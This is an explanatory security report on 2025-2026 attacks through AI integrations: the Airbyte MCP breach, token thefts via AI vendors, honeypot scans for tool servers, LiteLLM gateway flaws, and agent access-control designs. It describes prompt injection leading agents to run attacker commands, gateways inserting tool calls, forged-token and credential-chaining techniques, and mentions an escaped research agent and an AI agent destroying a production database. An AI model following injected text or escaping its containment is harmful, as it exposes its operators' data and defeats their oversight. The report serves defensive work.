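Airbyte copies data between business systems, so it stores credentials for many of its customers' databases and applications. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026), by Airbyte's chief executive, describes two weaknesses that let an attacker into its cloud service on 16 November. One of Airbyte's MCP servers had insufficient security controls, and Connector Builder, a public tool for making new connectors, could reach the company's internal network.

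The attacker began probing both at 02:18 Pacific time, in ways that resembled ordinary use. By 11:00 the attacker had access to the system that builds Airbyte's software and to its stored secrets, and at 18:20 first accessed customers' credentials. Airbyte declared a security incident at 22:36 and had shut down the whole service by 04:45 the next morning. For about 20% of its cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read their credentials or could not rule it out. It found no evidence that the attacker had taken the data the customers were copying.

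On 25 November the attacker published altered versions of Airbyte's software on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs. The attacker could still publish there after the previous week's revocations. For a few hours, anyone who installed the altered versions could have had credentials sent to an outside server. Customers of Airbyte's hybrid product were unaffected because it moves data on their own machines, which were isolated from the cloud service.

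Airbyte believes the attacker most likely used ARTEX. If so, this is the only recent case in which both the attacker and the target used AI, though Tricot's timeline does not separate what the attacker gained through the MCP server from what they gained through Connector Builder. Airbyte kept its MCP service offline after restoring most of its other services.

| Case | How the attacker got in | LLM integration as the entry | AI-assisted attacker |
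|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's customers, August 2025 | Stolen tokens of an AI chat agent | Yes | Not reported |
| Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | Stolen token of an AI office product | Yes | Suspected by its chief executive |
| Microsoft's report, November 2026 | Application secrets left on GitHub | No | Yes |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Exposed internal tool with a weak credential | No | Yes, a researcher's escaped agent |
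| Northflank, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Yes, in Wiz's assessment |
| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Airbyte, November 2026 | MCP server and connector-building tool | In part | Probably |

### Whether AI is incidental

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary supply-chain thefts, in which an attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers, and that the AI label adds little. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel case effectively a double supply chain attack. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* treats it as a result of companies adopting cloud software faster than they learn to secure it, a problem that would exist without AI.

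By contrast, *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classifies the case as an AI incident because the AI system was "the vector for the attack". That explanation is AI-generated, and it confuses the AI system with the company that sold it. The attacker broke into that company and took its tokens, and neither that company nor Vercel describes anyone manipulating the model.

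Other thefts from the same weeks also support the sceptic. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, someone used credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with Qubole, a data-processing vendor, to enter the accounts of customers who had set up trusted access for Qubole. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how the attacker then listed what was there, collected secrets and stored data, and tested other credentials found in the process. The attack closely resembles the one on Drift's customers, but the paper's description of it does not involve an AI integration.

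Tools that don't use AI can have excessive permissions too. Defang, a company that helps developers deploy software, had a GitHub application for testing with more permissions than it needed (Defang, 2026). On 12 November an attacker acting as that application got code into Defang's build system, copied its production credentials and used them to download its main database. The WorkOS sales tool also had roughly the same access as Pellworth's assistant, because it combined customer records with support messages and sales calls.

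The sceptic is right about how the thefts worked, because ordinary software holding the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers. Every step would still have worked if Drift had been a plain contact form connected to Salesforce, or if Context.ai had been a calendar application with "Allow All" permissions. The defences are therefore mostly the familiar ones of knowing which applications have access, limiting that access and revoking it quickly.

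But the test assumes that the ordinary software would have held the same tokens, and that is where AI products may make a difference. Three of their features matter:

- **Broad scopes.** A calendar application needs a calendar. An agent that is supposed to help with any office task has a plausible reason to ask for mail, files and everything else, and a user who wants it to be useful has a reason to agree.
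- **Many connections.** Each connected system makes an agent more capable, so its vendor collects tokens for many systems. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026), in *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, argue that agents made an old credential problem worse by "touching more systems with greater autonomy, more often". They were writing for Vercel, four months after its break-in, to promote a product that replaces stored tokens with short-lived ones limited to a task.
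- **Adoption by individuals.** An employee can connect a self-service AI tool to company data in a minute, without a contract or a security review.

These features fit Context.ai well, since its product was built to act across a user's applications and one employee adopted it alone. They fit Drift less well, because a sales tool without AI would also have needed access to Salesforce. AI contributed more directly at Airbyte. Companies publish MCP servers so that AI applications can use their services, and the server in this case gave the attacker another place to try.

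Nobody involved in these cases has published a comparison of the permissions that employees grant to AI products and to other software. It is reasonable to believe that AI products increase the number of tokens available to steal and the breadth of access they give, but the size of the increase can't be estimated without such a comparison.

A company can look for the tokens without that number. Pellworth's own inventory lists four connectors. If someone in sales had connected a slide-making agent to their work mailbox last spring, the agent would not appear in that inventory, and the staff who maintain the assistant would have no reason to know about it. The mail service's list of authorised applications would show the agent and its permissions, and an administrator could revoke its access there or require approval before anyone grants it again.

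## 2026: scanning for tool servers and break-ins at model gateways

The thefts from Drift's customers and Vercel began with a break-in at a vendor. Attackers can also search the internet for systems that companies run themselves and have left open to outsiders. In 2026 they searched for tool servers and for model gateways, which are proxies that route an organisation's requests to model providers and often store its keys.

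Late in 2025 there was still little sign of attacks on tool servers. The security company GreyNoise set up three honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks, to imitate MCP servers. One was open to anyone, one required a key, and one looked like a developer's server with a key left in plain view. Scanners found all three within days, but nobody sent an attack written for MCP. mbgsec's short commentary *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) called it strange that not even security companies' internet-wide scans had turned up. But GreyNoise's wider sensor network was already recording more searches for MCP servers.

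### Four sets of field observations

Four later sets of observations show more interest. GreyNoise also ran decoys of Ollama, software for running models on one's own machines. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe what decoys run by their company, Pillar Security, recorded. For *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, a SANS Internet Storm Center diary, Santander Pelaez (2026) read the logs of an ordinary web host with a few quiet sites and used no decoys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* draws on decoys of the model gateway LiteLLM and other AI software.

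| Source | Period | Sensors | Count | What visitors sought | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Decoy Ollama servers | 91,403 sessions | Open routes to paid models, and servers that connect out on request | A few persistent operators were building lists of targets |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | Decoy AI servers | 35,000 sessions | Model access to resell, and by late January mostly tool servers (60% of traffic) | Resale was organised, but the purpose of the tool-server search is unknown |
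| Santander Pelaez | 14 days, published July 2026 | Logs of one small web host | Valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses | Tool servers, assistants' configuration files, open models | Scanners look for tool servers even on hosts that have none |
| Wiz | 90 days, published August 2026 | Decoys of LiteLLM and other AI software | No total given | Keys and computing power | Attackers knew the products and used their published flaws |

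Two addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions, or 88%, in eleven days, so the large session counts do not mean that many people were attacking. Whoever ran them sent the decoys harmless questions to find out which models would answer. GreyNoise attributes this to a professional because both addresses had long been used to exploit other software.

One of the two addresses is also in a range that Cohen and Fogel link to a marketplace for stolen model access, so the two companies probably counted some of the same activity. The marketplace's operators tested newly found servers an average of two to eight hours after public scans and sold access to more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

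### What a correct handshake shows

An ordinary web probe requests a page and checks the status code, which shows that something answers at that address but not what it is. The requests that Santander Pelaez found each contained a correctly formed MCP opening message with a real version number. Whoever sent them was using software written for MCP, which could recognise a working tool server by its reply and then request its list of tools.

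A correct handshake does not show who sent it or why, and the number of addresses can't show whether a scan came from one researcher. Santander Pelaez concludes from the 49 addresses that this scan was broad and distributed, not the work of one researcher. But one campaign against GreyNoise's decoys used 62 addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of its attacks had the same technical fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

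Cohen and Fogel infer that the search for tool servers is preparation for lateral movement, because such servers often connect to files, databases and internal services. The people running a decoy can't observe that movement, because the decoy has no real company behind it for a visitor to move into. Someone looking for free model access or a machine to mine cryptocurrency on might send the same first messages.

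Researchers left a decoy tool server open from May to July 2026 and recorded what visitors did after the handshake. According to OffSeq, which summarises threat reports, about 1,000 sources reached it and 596 communicated over MCP, but only 24 of those 596, about 4%, went on to exploit the server. The 24 ran 628 shell commands, read 255 files and made 248 lookups in a secrets store. Nineteen of them looked for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container, the isolated environment in which the server ran.

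Attackers later used three stolen credentials against a live account in Amazon's cloud, in two cases to run models. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Because there was only one decoy and few active visitors, a single busy operator could account for much of that rise.

Newer figures suggest that scanners now routinely look for tool servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoys that the company Vectoral launched in late October. Over four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests were only for taking inventory, such as listing the models a server offered.

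Searches for tool servers made up 1.4% of the requests but came from 2,161 addresses, 19% of all addresses. (Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests, but 1.4% of all requests would be about 6,000, so his table, which lists the figure under addresses, is probably right.) The 1.4% is not comparable with Pillar's 60%, because the mix of traffic depends on what a decoy appears to offer, and Vectoral's decoys imitated gateways and model servers.

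### Why attackers want a model gateway

Without a gateway, every application that uses a model needs its own copy of a provider's key, and there is no single place to set budgets or check usage. A gateway stores the provider keys centrally and gives each team a virtual key that works only at the gateway and that an administrator can cancel separately.

LiteLLM is one of the most popular open-source gateways and connects applications to over 100 providers. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, research for Wiz, estimates that about a third of cloud environments contain it. To do its job, a LiteLLM server can hold:

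- keys for every model provider the company uses;
- a master key that controls the gateway itself;
- the login for a database of settings and virtual keys;
- connections to tool servers, and through them to internal systems.

Every prompt and reply also passes through the gateway. Like Drift, it holds many credentials in one place, though they usually all belong to one company. If Pellworth routed its assistant through a gateway and registered its tool servers there, an attacker who took over the gateway could reach tickets, customer records and invoices without having to influence the model.

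Shriki found that about 295 of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateway servers (9.6%) either accepted the default master key or required no login. Anyone who found one could use it as an administrator.

### The missing checks in LiteLLM

Even a gateway that required a login could admit attackers without valid credentials. LiteLLM's endpoint for tool calls accepts both the gateway's own keys and OAuth tokens that it passes on to an outside service such as GitHub. If a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as an OAuth token and opened a session. It did not check whether any service had issued the token, so an attacker could make one up.

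Which tools the attacker could then use depended on a setting that opens a tool server to every user. LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for "internal knowledge bases, calendar integrations" and other low-risk tools. That is reasonable if every user is an employee, but this flaw (CVE-2026-59822) let anyone on the internet act as a user.

Another flaw (CVE-2026-42271) was in a feature for testing a tool server's settings before saving them. The gateway would start any program the user named in those settings. This required a login, but a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM is built on, could let an attacker skip it. The security firm Horizon3.ai rated the two flaws together 10.0, the highest possible severity, according to The Hacker News (2026).

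The table adds other weaknesses that Shriki and Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describe.

| Part of LiteLLM | Missing check | What this exposed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance for tool calls (CVE-2026-59822) | Whether any service had issued the token | Tools open to all users | Fixed |
| Test of a tool server's settings (CVE-2026-42271) | Which program the user asked the gateway to start | Control of the gateway | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
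| Custom filters (CVE-2026-59821) | What an administrator's own code may do | Full control of the server | Fixed |
| Gateway with no login configured | Whether the visitor was an administrator | Administrator rights for everyone | Fixed |
| Forwarding to other addresses | Whether the destination was allowed | The server's cloud credentials | Not fixed, because it does not count as a vulnerability |
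| Test of a model connection | Whether the destination was allowed | Master key and provider keys | Open for several releases after an incomplete fix |

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected by the flaw in the tool-call entrance. A company that stopped updating at 1.83.7 would therefore have closed the settings flaw and still have accepted made-up tokens.

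Further flaws let ordinary users become administrators. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of three that gave a user with default permissions full control of the server. In October 2026, the security company Check Point reported two more, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). *Check Point Reports LiteLLM Flaws Enabling Admin Takeover and API Key Theft* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that low-privilege users could exploit them to hijack administrators' accounts and steal provider keys. Such flaws undermine the main advantage of virtual keys, which is that a stolen one should give a thief very little access.

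One of the three flaws in Obsidian's chain became public on 10 April 2026, and Zenity's decoys recorded the first attempts to exploit it within five days. Eight addresses sent nearly 600 such requests over six weeks. In another campaign, attackers tried almost 3,000 times to use the model-connection test to make the gateway send its keys to their server. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw in the settings test, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

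Installing every update immediately also carries risk. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes how a group called TeamPCP got malicious code into LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The code stole cloud credentials and keys from the machines that installed it, so a well-configured gateway with a strong login offered no protection.

### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

Decoys can't show what happens to a real company after a break-in. In August 2026, Microsoft described three intrusions, into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server and a Kestra server.

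**LiteLLM.** The attackers moved from the gateway to its database.

1. The attackers got their own code to run inside the gateway's process. Microsoft thinks they probably combined the flaw in the settings test with the one in Starlette.
2. They read the process's environment variables, looking for provider keys, the master key and the login for the gateway's database.
3. They prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed scheduled jobs belonging to rival miners.
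4. They used the stolen login to enter the database, a PostgreSQL service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. There they copied records of the configured models, which could include provider keys, and of the virtual keys.
5. They added a login key of their own to a service account so that they could return.

Step 4 is lateral movement in the strict sense, but the move was short because the gateway used that database all the time. As in Tenable's attack on Copilot Studio, a firewall that admitted only the expected machine would not have stopped it. Restricting the database login's permissions would have done little to protect these particular records, because the gateway has to read them to do its job.

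Besides repairing the gateway, the company would have had to replace the copied provider keys and the database login. Microsoft does not report that the attackers moved from the database into any other system.

**RAGFlow** searches a company's documents, passes relevant passages to a model, and stores each customer's model settings. In this case, the server fetched an address the attackers supplied, which looked like a test for request forgery. Several days later, the attackers ran code in the same service. Microsoft could not tell which flaw allowed them to run it.

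The attackers then changed RAGFlow so that it sent them a copy of any provider key a user entered. A company that responded in the usual way, by replacing its keys, would have given the attackers the new ones too unless it had first removed their code. The change could also survive a restart.

**Kestra** runs automated workflows that carry out tasks on other systems. The attackers probably used a flaw that let them bypass the login (CVE-2026-49869), and then created a workflow that ran their commands. From there they could reach the control interface of Docker, which runs programs in containers, and they used it to read the environment variables of other containers on the machine. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner. The attack did not depend on the system having a language model.

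In these three cases, the products' different functions mattered less to the attackers than the credentials and processors they could use. Three cases are too few to show how common such break-ins are.

### Mostly stolen keys and cryptocurrency mining

The intruders in these reports mostly stole keys and mined cryptocurrency. All three of Microsoft's cases involved credential theft, and two involved mining. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* on the security company Darktrace's findings about miners on gateways connected to Amazon's model service. Mining needs only a processor, so these attackers could make money without looking at their victims' data or tools.

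Attackers also mined cryptocurrency on Wiz's decoys. Some knew LiteLLM well enough to get its master key from the running program's memory. An ordinary search of the disk would not have found the key.

Wiz also reports what it calls blind prompt injection against frameworks for building agents. In these attacks, text in a request leads an agent to run a command that contacts the attacker's server. The attacker never sees the agent's answer, but the contact confirms that the injection worked. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Wiz did not capture the injected text, so it inferred the likely form from the commands that ran and from published techniques. If Wiz is right, criminals were using prompt injection by mid-2026, but to take over servers rather than to search company documents.

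A stolen provider key can be worth more than the processor. Read and McCarthy tracked two companies' keys that attackers had taken from one of the platforms breached in October. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested both keys in a one-minute sweep that covered keys from several organisations. For the next few days, a small program only checked that the keys still worked.

On the fourth day, the thieves began using one key heavily. Over 30 hours they made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service, and about 90% succeeded. The key's policy allowed them to spread calls across all of Amazon's regions, so the service slowed only about 6% of the calls. Limiting the policy to the regions the company used would have made the theft slower and easier to notice.

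Some intruders used the model access for further attacks. Zenity recorded someone running an AI penetration-testing agent through a decoy against a French online shop. In October 2026, Sekoia described a similar attempt on a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. The intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to make its agent analyse reconnaissance results on other targets. A company whose server was misused this way might first hear of it from the victim.

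### Attacks that went further

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, describes an attack that destroyed a production database. It started on a server running Langflow, another tool for building AI applications, where a missing login check let the attacker run code. The attacker collected keys, copied Langflow's database and scanned the internal network, then found a file store that still had its default password and took another credential from it.

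The attacker's main target was a separate server that held a company's production database. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. The encryption key appeared once on the attacker's screen and was never saved, so the victim could not have recovered the items even by paying the ransom. Clark thinks an AI agent carried out the whole operation, partly because it diagnosed and corrected a failed login in 31 seconds.

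The attack looks like the move that Cohen and Fogel feared, from an exposed AI server to a company's most important data. The attacker logged in to the production database as its chief administrator, but Sysdig does not know where the password came from. Clark's references to planted text suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy, in which case it would have had no connection to the victim. The case shows an attacker using an AI server as a base, but not that credentials from that server opened the database.

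Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. Ransomware groups usually want to reach well beyond the first machine, so a gateway might be only their starting point.

An attacker who controls a gateway can also reach the people who use it. A model's proposed tool calls pass through the gateway on their way to the application, and Obsidian Security demonstrated that an attacker who controls LiteLLM can insert their own. Coding agents such as Claude Code may then carry out the inserted calls on a developer's computer. Lenhard recorded visitors trying to replace the model that a decoy served, which could have the same effect. Nobody has reported a company losing data this way.

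An attacker who controlled the model gateway at Pellworth could write a database query themselves and send it to the assistant as if the model had proposed it. They would not need to plant text in a ticket and hope that the model followed it, so training the model to resist injected text would not help. A confirmation step would still give the employee a chance to stop the query, and the database would still reject anything that the assistant's login did not permit.

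## Access control, 2023 to 2026: whose permissions the integration uses

Pellworth decided what the assistant's logins permit when it set up the connectors.

Suppose the company has 200,000 customer records and assigns each support employee 40 customers at a time. An employee opens a ticket from one of those customers and asks the assistant about the customer's contract. The number of records the assistant can access depends on whose permissions it uses.

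| Design | Whose permissions count | Records the assistant can read |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The assistant's | 200,000 |
| Delegated access | The employee's | 40 |
| Separate agent identity with a grant for each task | The employee's, the agent's and the task's together | 1 |

### One shared service account

Everyone who uses Pellworth's assistant gets the same 200,000 records through the connector's service account. The records system logs every request under the assistant's name, so an investigator can't tell from that log which employee made each request. The job-site chatbot that researchers attacked in 2023 had the same arrangement.

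Tool servers still commonly use a single stored credential. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that the official servers for GitHub, the monitoring software Grafana and the payment company Stripe each take one credential at startup, which ties the running server to one identity. GitHub's credential can be a person's own token, but a company that wants two people to have different permissions still has to run two copies of the server.

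The post argues that these developers are not being lazy, because they have no standard way to pass a user's identity to the service behind the tool server, MCP forbids them to forward the user's token, and the alternative is to build OAuth into every server. The claim that there is no standard way is a little too strong. The token exchange standard covers part of the problem, but only where the authorization servers involved support it.

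A shared account is fine for data that every user may see anyway, such as Pellworth's repair manuals. It suits customer records badly.

### Delegated access

With delegated access, the records system applies the employee's own permissions, so the assistant can read 40 records instead of 200,000. Text injected into the ticket could still make the assistant fetch the other 39 customers' details. It could also make the assistant edit or delete records if the token allows that, even though the employee only asked a question.

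The records system may not detect that software is involved. Token Security, which sells identity products for AI agents, had this problem with its own agent, Rehearsal, which answers questions by operating the company's product in the user's browser. According to The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), the server could not distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's because a session cookie does not identify who is controlling the session.

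Token Security responded by giving the agent less power than the user. Rehearsal can't save anything without the user's approval, and it doesn't fill in secret fields. The company could impose these limits because it wrote both the agent and the application. Another developer's browser agent working in Pellworth's records system would look like the employee. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests, which identifies the agent but not the person it works for.

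### A separate identity and a grant for each task

The third design gives the assistant its own identity, keeps the employee's identity in the request, and adds a grant for the task. The effective permission is the intersection of what all three allow:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U*, *A* and *T* are the permission sets of the user, the agent and the task. Each permission is a pair of an action and a record.

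- The employee may read and edit 40 records, so *U* has 80 pairs.
- The assistant may read, but never edit, the records of the 3,000 customers with open tickets, so *A* has 3,000 pairs.
- The task is to read the record of the customer in this ticket, so *T* has one pair.

The intersection contains only that pair. If the ticket belonged to a colleague's customer, *U* would not contain the record and the assistant would get nothing. If someone carelessly included editing in the task grant, *A* would still exclude it.

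Hardy's compiler from 1988 shows why the rule uses an intersection. The compiler could write wherever either the user or its operators had permission, a union of their permissions. An intersection would have protected the billing file, because the user had no right to it. But it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its usage statistics, because users had no right to the directory that held them. Software therefore needs to make a separate request, under its own authority alone, for work it does for itself.

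The closest match to this rule in the standards is a July 2026 draft for the IETF, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It describes access tokens with one field for the agent and another for the user. The service holding the data must consider both, along with the token's other fields, when deciding whether to allow access. The draft leaves the policy to each company, so it would permit a looser rule than the intersection.

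Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions, but they put the method out of scope. This is the hard part, because if the model draws up the list after it has read the ticket, injected text can influence the list too.

Pellworth could avoid that by having ordinary software copy the customer number from a field in the ticket system. But anyone can fill in Pellworth's web form, so unless customers have to log in first, a stranger could file a ticket in someone else's name and choose which single record the assistant opens.

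Access is also hard to narrow for some tasks. An employee who asks which heat pumps in the north are overdue for a service needs an answer drawn from thousands of records. A separate tool that returns only a list of appointments might work, but someone would have to build it.

### Calculating reach

A task grant limits what the assistant's own tokens open. An attacker can also use whatever credentials they find behind those tokens, and the full reach comes from repeating one step:

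1. Start with everything the tokens open. Call this *R*₀.
2. Look for credentials that someone with access to *R*₀ could read, and add everything those credentials open. The result is *R*₁.
3. Do the same with *R*₁, and continue until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ *K*(*R*ₙ), where *K*(*R*ₙ) is the set of systems an attacker can open with credentials readable in *R*ₙ. The process must end because a company and its suppliers have a finite number of systems.

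Suppose a Pellworth employee once pasted a cloud key into an internal note on a customer's ticket while trying to get a stuck upload fixed. The key opens the storage account where the company keeps its nightly backups. The assistant works under a task grant for that ticket and that customer.

| Round | Credential found | What it opens | Customer records within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | One ticket and one customer record | 1 |
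| 1 | Cloud key in the ticket | Backups of the customer records and the SQL database | 200,000 |
| 2 | Courier firm's key, in the backed-up settings table | The courier firm's system | 200,000 |
| 3 | None | Nothing new, so the calculation ends | 200,000 |

The grant works as intended, but the attacker still gets every customer record, just as with the service account. The attacker who stole data from Drift's customers searched support cases for this kind of key.

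The calculation assumes that the attacker can copy what they read and use it elsewhere. An attacker who has taken over the tool server can do this, but one who relies on injected text first has to get the assistant to send them the key, perhaps in a reply to the ticket, because the assistant has no tool that could use a cloud key.

The result can also be too high, because some of the keys will have expired or will work only from certain machines, or too low, because software flaws let attackers into systems for which they have no credential. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, AI agents combined exploits with harvested credentials to move across cloud, internal-network and source-code systems. *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (The Hacker News, 2026) uses this example to show that direct permissions do not reveal every route.

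Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text can't make it disclose them. That rule covers credentials the company issues to the agent, but it can't cover a key that someone has typed into the data. Pellworth has to find and replace that key, which would have posed less risk if it had allowed only uploads or had expired the same evening.

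### Tokens for one recipient

If several services accept the same token, anyone who steals it from one can use it at the others. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires each token to name its recipient. The client states which tool server it wants a token for, both when it requests authorization and when it collects the token, and the tool server must reject any token issued for a different recipient.

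The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a tool server from forwarding the token it received when it calls another service. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. A client that holds a token for the other service could use it there directly and bypass the tool server's rate limits and monitoring. The other service's logs may show the wrong caller. And if a tool server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token could use the server as a proxy to get data out.

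The tool server can exchange the token for a new one instead of forwarding it, using the token exchange standard, RFC 8693. At Pellworth, this would work as follows.

1. The assistant obtains a token for the customer-records tool server and sends it with the call.
2. The tool server checks that the token is valid and names the tool server as its recipient.
3. It sends the token to the authorization server and asks for one that the records system will accept.
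4. The authorization server checks its policy and issues a new token, which names the employee as the user and the records system as the recipient. The new token can have a narrower scope.
5. The records system checks the new token and applies the employee's permissions.

Someone who finds the first token in a log can't use it at the mail service or the records system, but can use it at the tool server until it expires, unless something ties it to its sender. An attacker who controls the tool server can exchange tokens as they arrive, and so gets the access of whoever is using the assistant at the time. A stored service-account credential would be worse, because it would give the same attacker access to every record at any time.

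The ban on forwarding tokens does not require token exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for the service behind the tool server, and a tool server can meet that requirement by logging in with its own service account. Pellworth could therefore follow every MCP rule on tokens and still leave all 200,000 records open to the assistant.

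When a tool consists of several small services that call each other, tokens also pass between those services. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They recommend exchanging the access token, when a request enters the tool, for a transaction token that is tied to the details of one transaction and doesn't work if the amount is changed.

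### Short lifetimes and revocation

An access token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to an attacker who finds it in last week's logs. MCP recommends short lifetimes for access tokens, and Kasselman and colleagues describe them as an alternative to revocation, since nobody has to remember to revoke a credential that expires by itself.

But agents often work for hours. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that an agent may continue long after the user has left, which makes refresh tokens more important. To limit the damage from a stolen refresh token, MCP requires the authorization server to rotate these tokens for applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on an employee's own computer. Each time the application uses a refresh token, the server issues a new one and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the real application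 both try to use the same token, the server can detect the theft from the second attempt.

Revoking a token doesn't always stop it from working immediately. A service that checks signed tokens without contacting the server that issued them will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The delay can last up to the token's full lifetime, which might be ten minutes or a day. The service can instead check each token with the issuer, which requires an extra request. Kasselman and colleagues also describe notices that an issuer sends to other systems when it ends a session or detects possible theft. A system that receives such a notice must stop relying on its stored tokens and earlier decisions.

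In September 2026 the US standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA finished guidance on these questions for federal agencies and their cloud providers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. NIST (2026) says the guidance is meant to help organisations keep attackers from obtaining tokens. It addresses tokens in general, and agents are only one kind of software that holds them.

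### A check on every call

Leaving a tool off a user's list doesn't stop their client from requesting it. MCP therefore requires the client to send its token with every web request, and requires any server that uses authorization to verify each request.

A valid token with the right scope is still not enough to authorize a call. A scope such as "read customer records" doesn't specify whose records, and Model Context Protocol guidance lists treating a token's scopes as sufficient as a common mistake. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by the access-control company Permit.io, makes the same distinction between OAuth, which delegates access, and a separate policy, which has to decide whether a particular call should run. Permit.io sells software for such policies, but the point holds whether or not a company uses it. At Pellworth, a few lines in the tool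 server compare the requested customer number with the one in the ticket.

Tool labels cannot replace that check. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive so clients know when to ask the user for approval. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* warns that these labels are only hints, and that an attacker who controls the agent can skip the approval dialog and send the call directly.

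The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished order, now gives the client a reference number to send with the next call. If the server doesn't verify whose order it is, anyone who guesses or obtains the number can change the order. *Security Best Practices* recommends storing the order under the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and rejecting the number when it comes from anyone else.

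### MCP's authorization rules since March 2025

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1 | Tool servers had no common way to control access |
| June 2025 | Explicit ban on forwarding a client's token | Services trusting tokens meant for someone else |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for further scopes when they need them | Broad permissions granted at the start |
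| June 2026 | Optional extension for central control by a company | A separate approval for every employee and server |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on which authorization server issued what | Clients that deal with many authorization servers |

The rules Model Context Protocol (2025) published in March required anyone who implemented authorization to use OAuth 2.1. Tool servers had to act as OAuth providers, so anyone publishing a calendar tool, for example, also had to run a login service. In April, the contributor localden (2025) proposed that tool servers rely on an outside identity provider and only check its tokens. The current rules separate the two roles in this way, though a company may still run both on one machine.

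The November revision of Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced incremental consent, which comes closest to a task grant. A client starts with few permissions. When it attempts an operation that needs more, the server rejects the attempt and lists the missing scopes, and the client then requests them from the authorization server.

In practice, permissions tend to grow. When a client needs new scopes, it has to request them together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An assistant that read an invoice in the morning and changed an address at noon will still hold both permissions in the afternoon, whatever it is working on. If a server doesn't name any scopes when a client first connects, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to be minimal, but publishing all possible scopes is among the common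 mistakes listed in its documentation.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol addresses an attack on clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of these servers tries to make the client send it a login code that an honest server issued. The client must now record which server it is sending the user to, and reject the response if it names a different issuer. This check can't help when an honest server leaves out its name. Servers are only advised to include it for now, but a later revision is expected to require it. Clients are also forbidden to reuse one authorization server's credentials with another.

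*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls the July revision a "decisive security-hardening pass" that turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. Tabata, writing for the same foundation, says the revision introduced no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mainly clarified how established practice applies. Tabata's description fits better because the requirement that most affects reach, that a server accept only tokens meant for it, was already a year old.

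Two exemptions in MCP matter more to Pellworth than any of these refinements. Authorization remains optional, and its authorization rules apply only to tool servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program beside the client takes its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a configuration file.

### Agent identity at NIST and the IETF

MCP's rules cover the connection between a client and a tool server. They don't settle what an agent is in a company's identity records, and work on that question is recent and unfinished.

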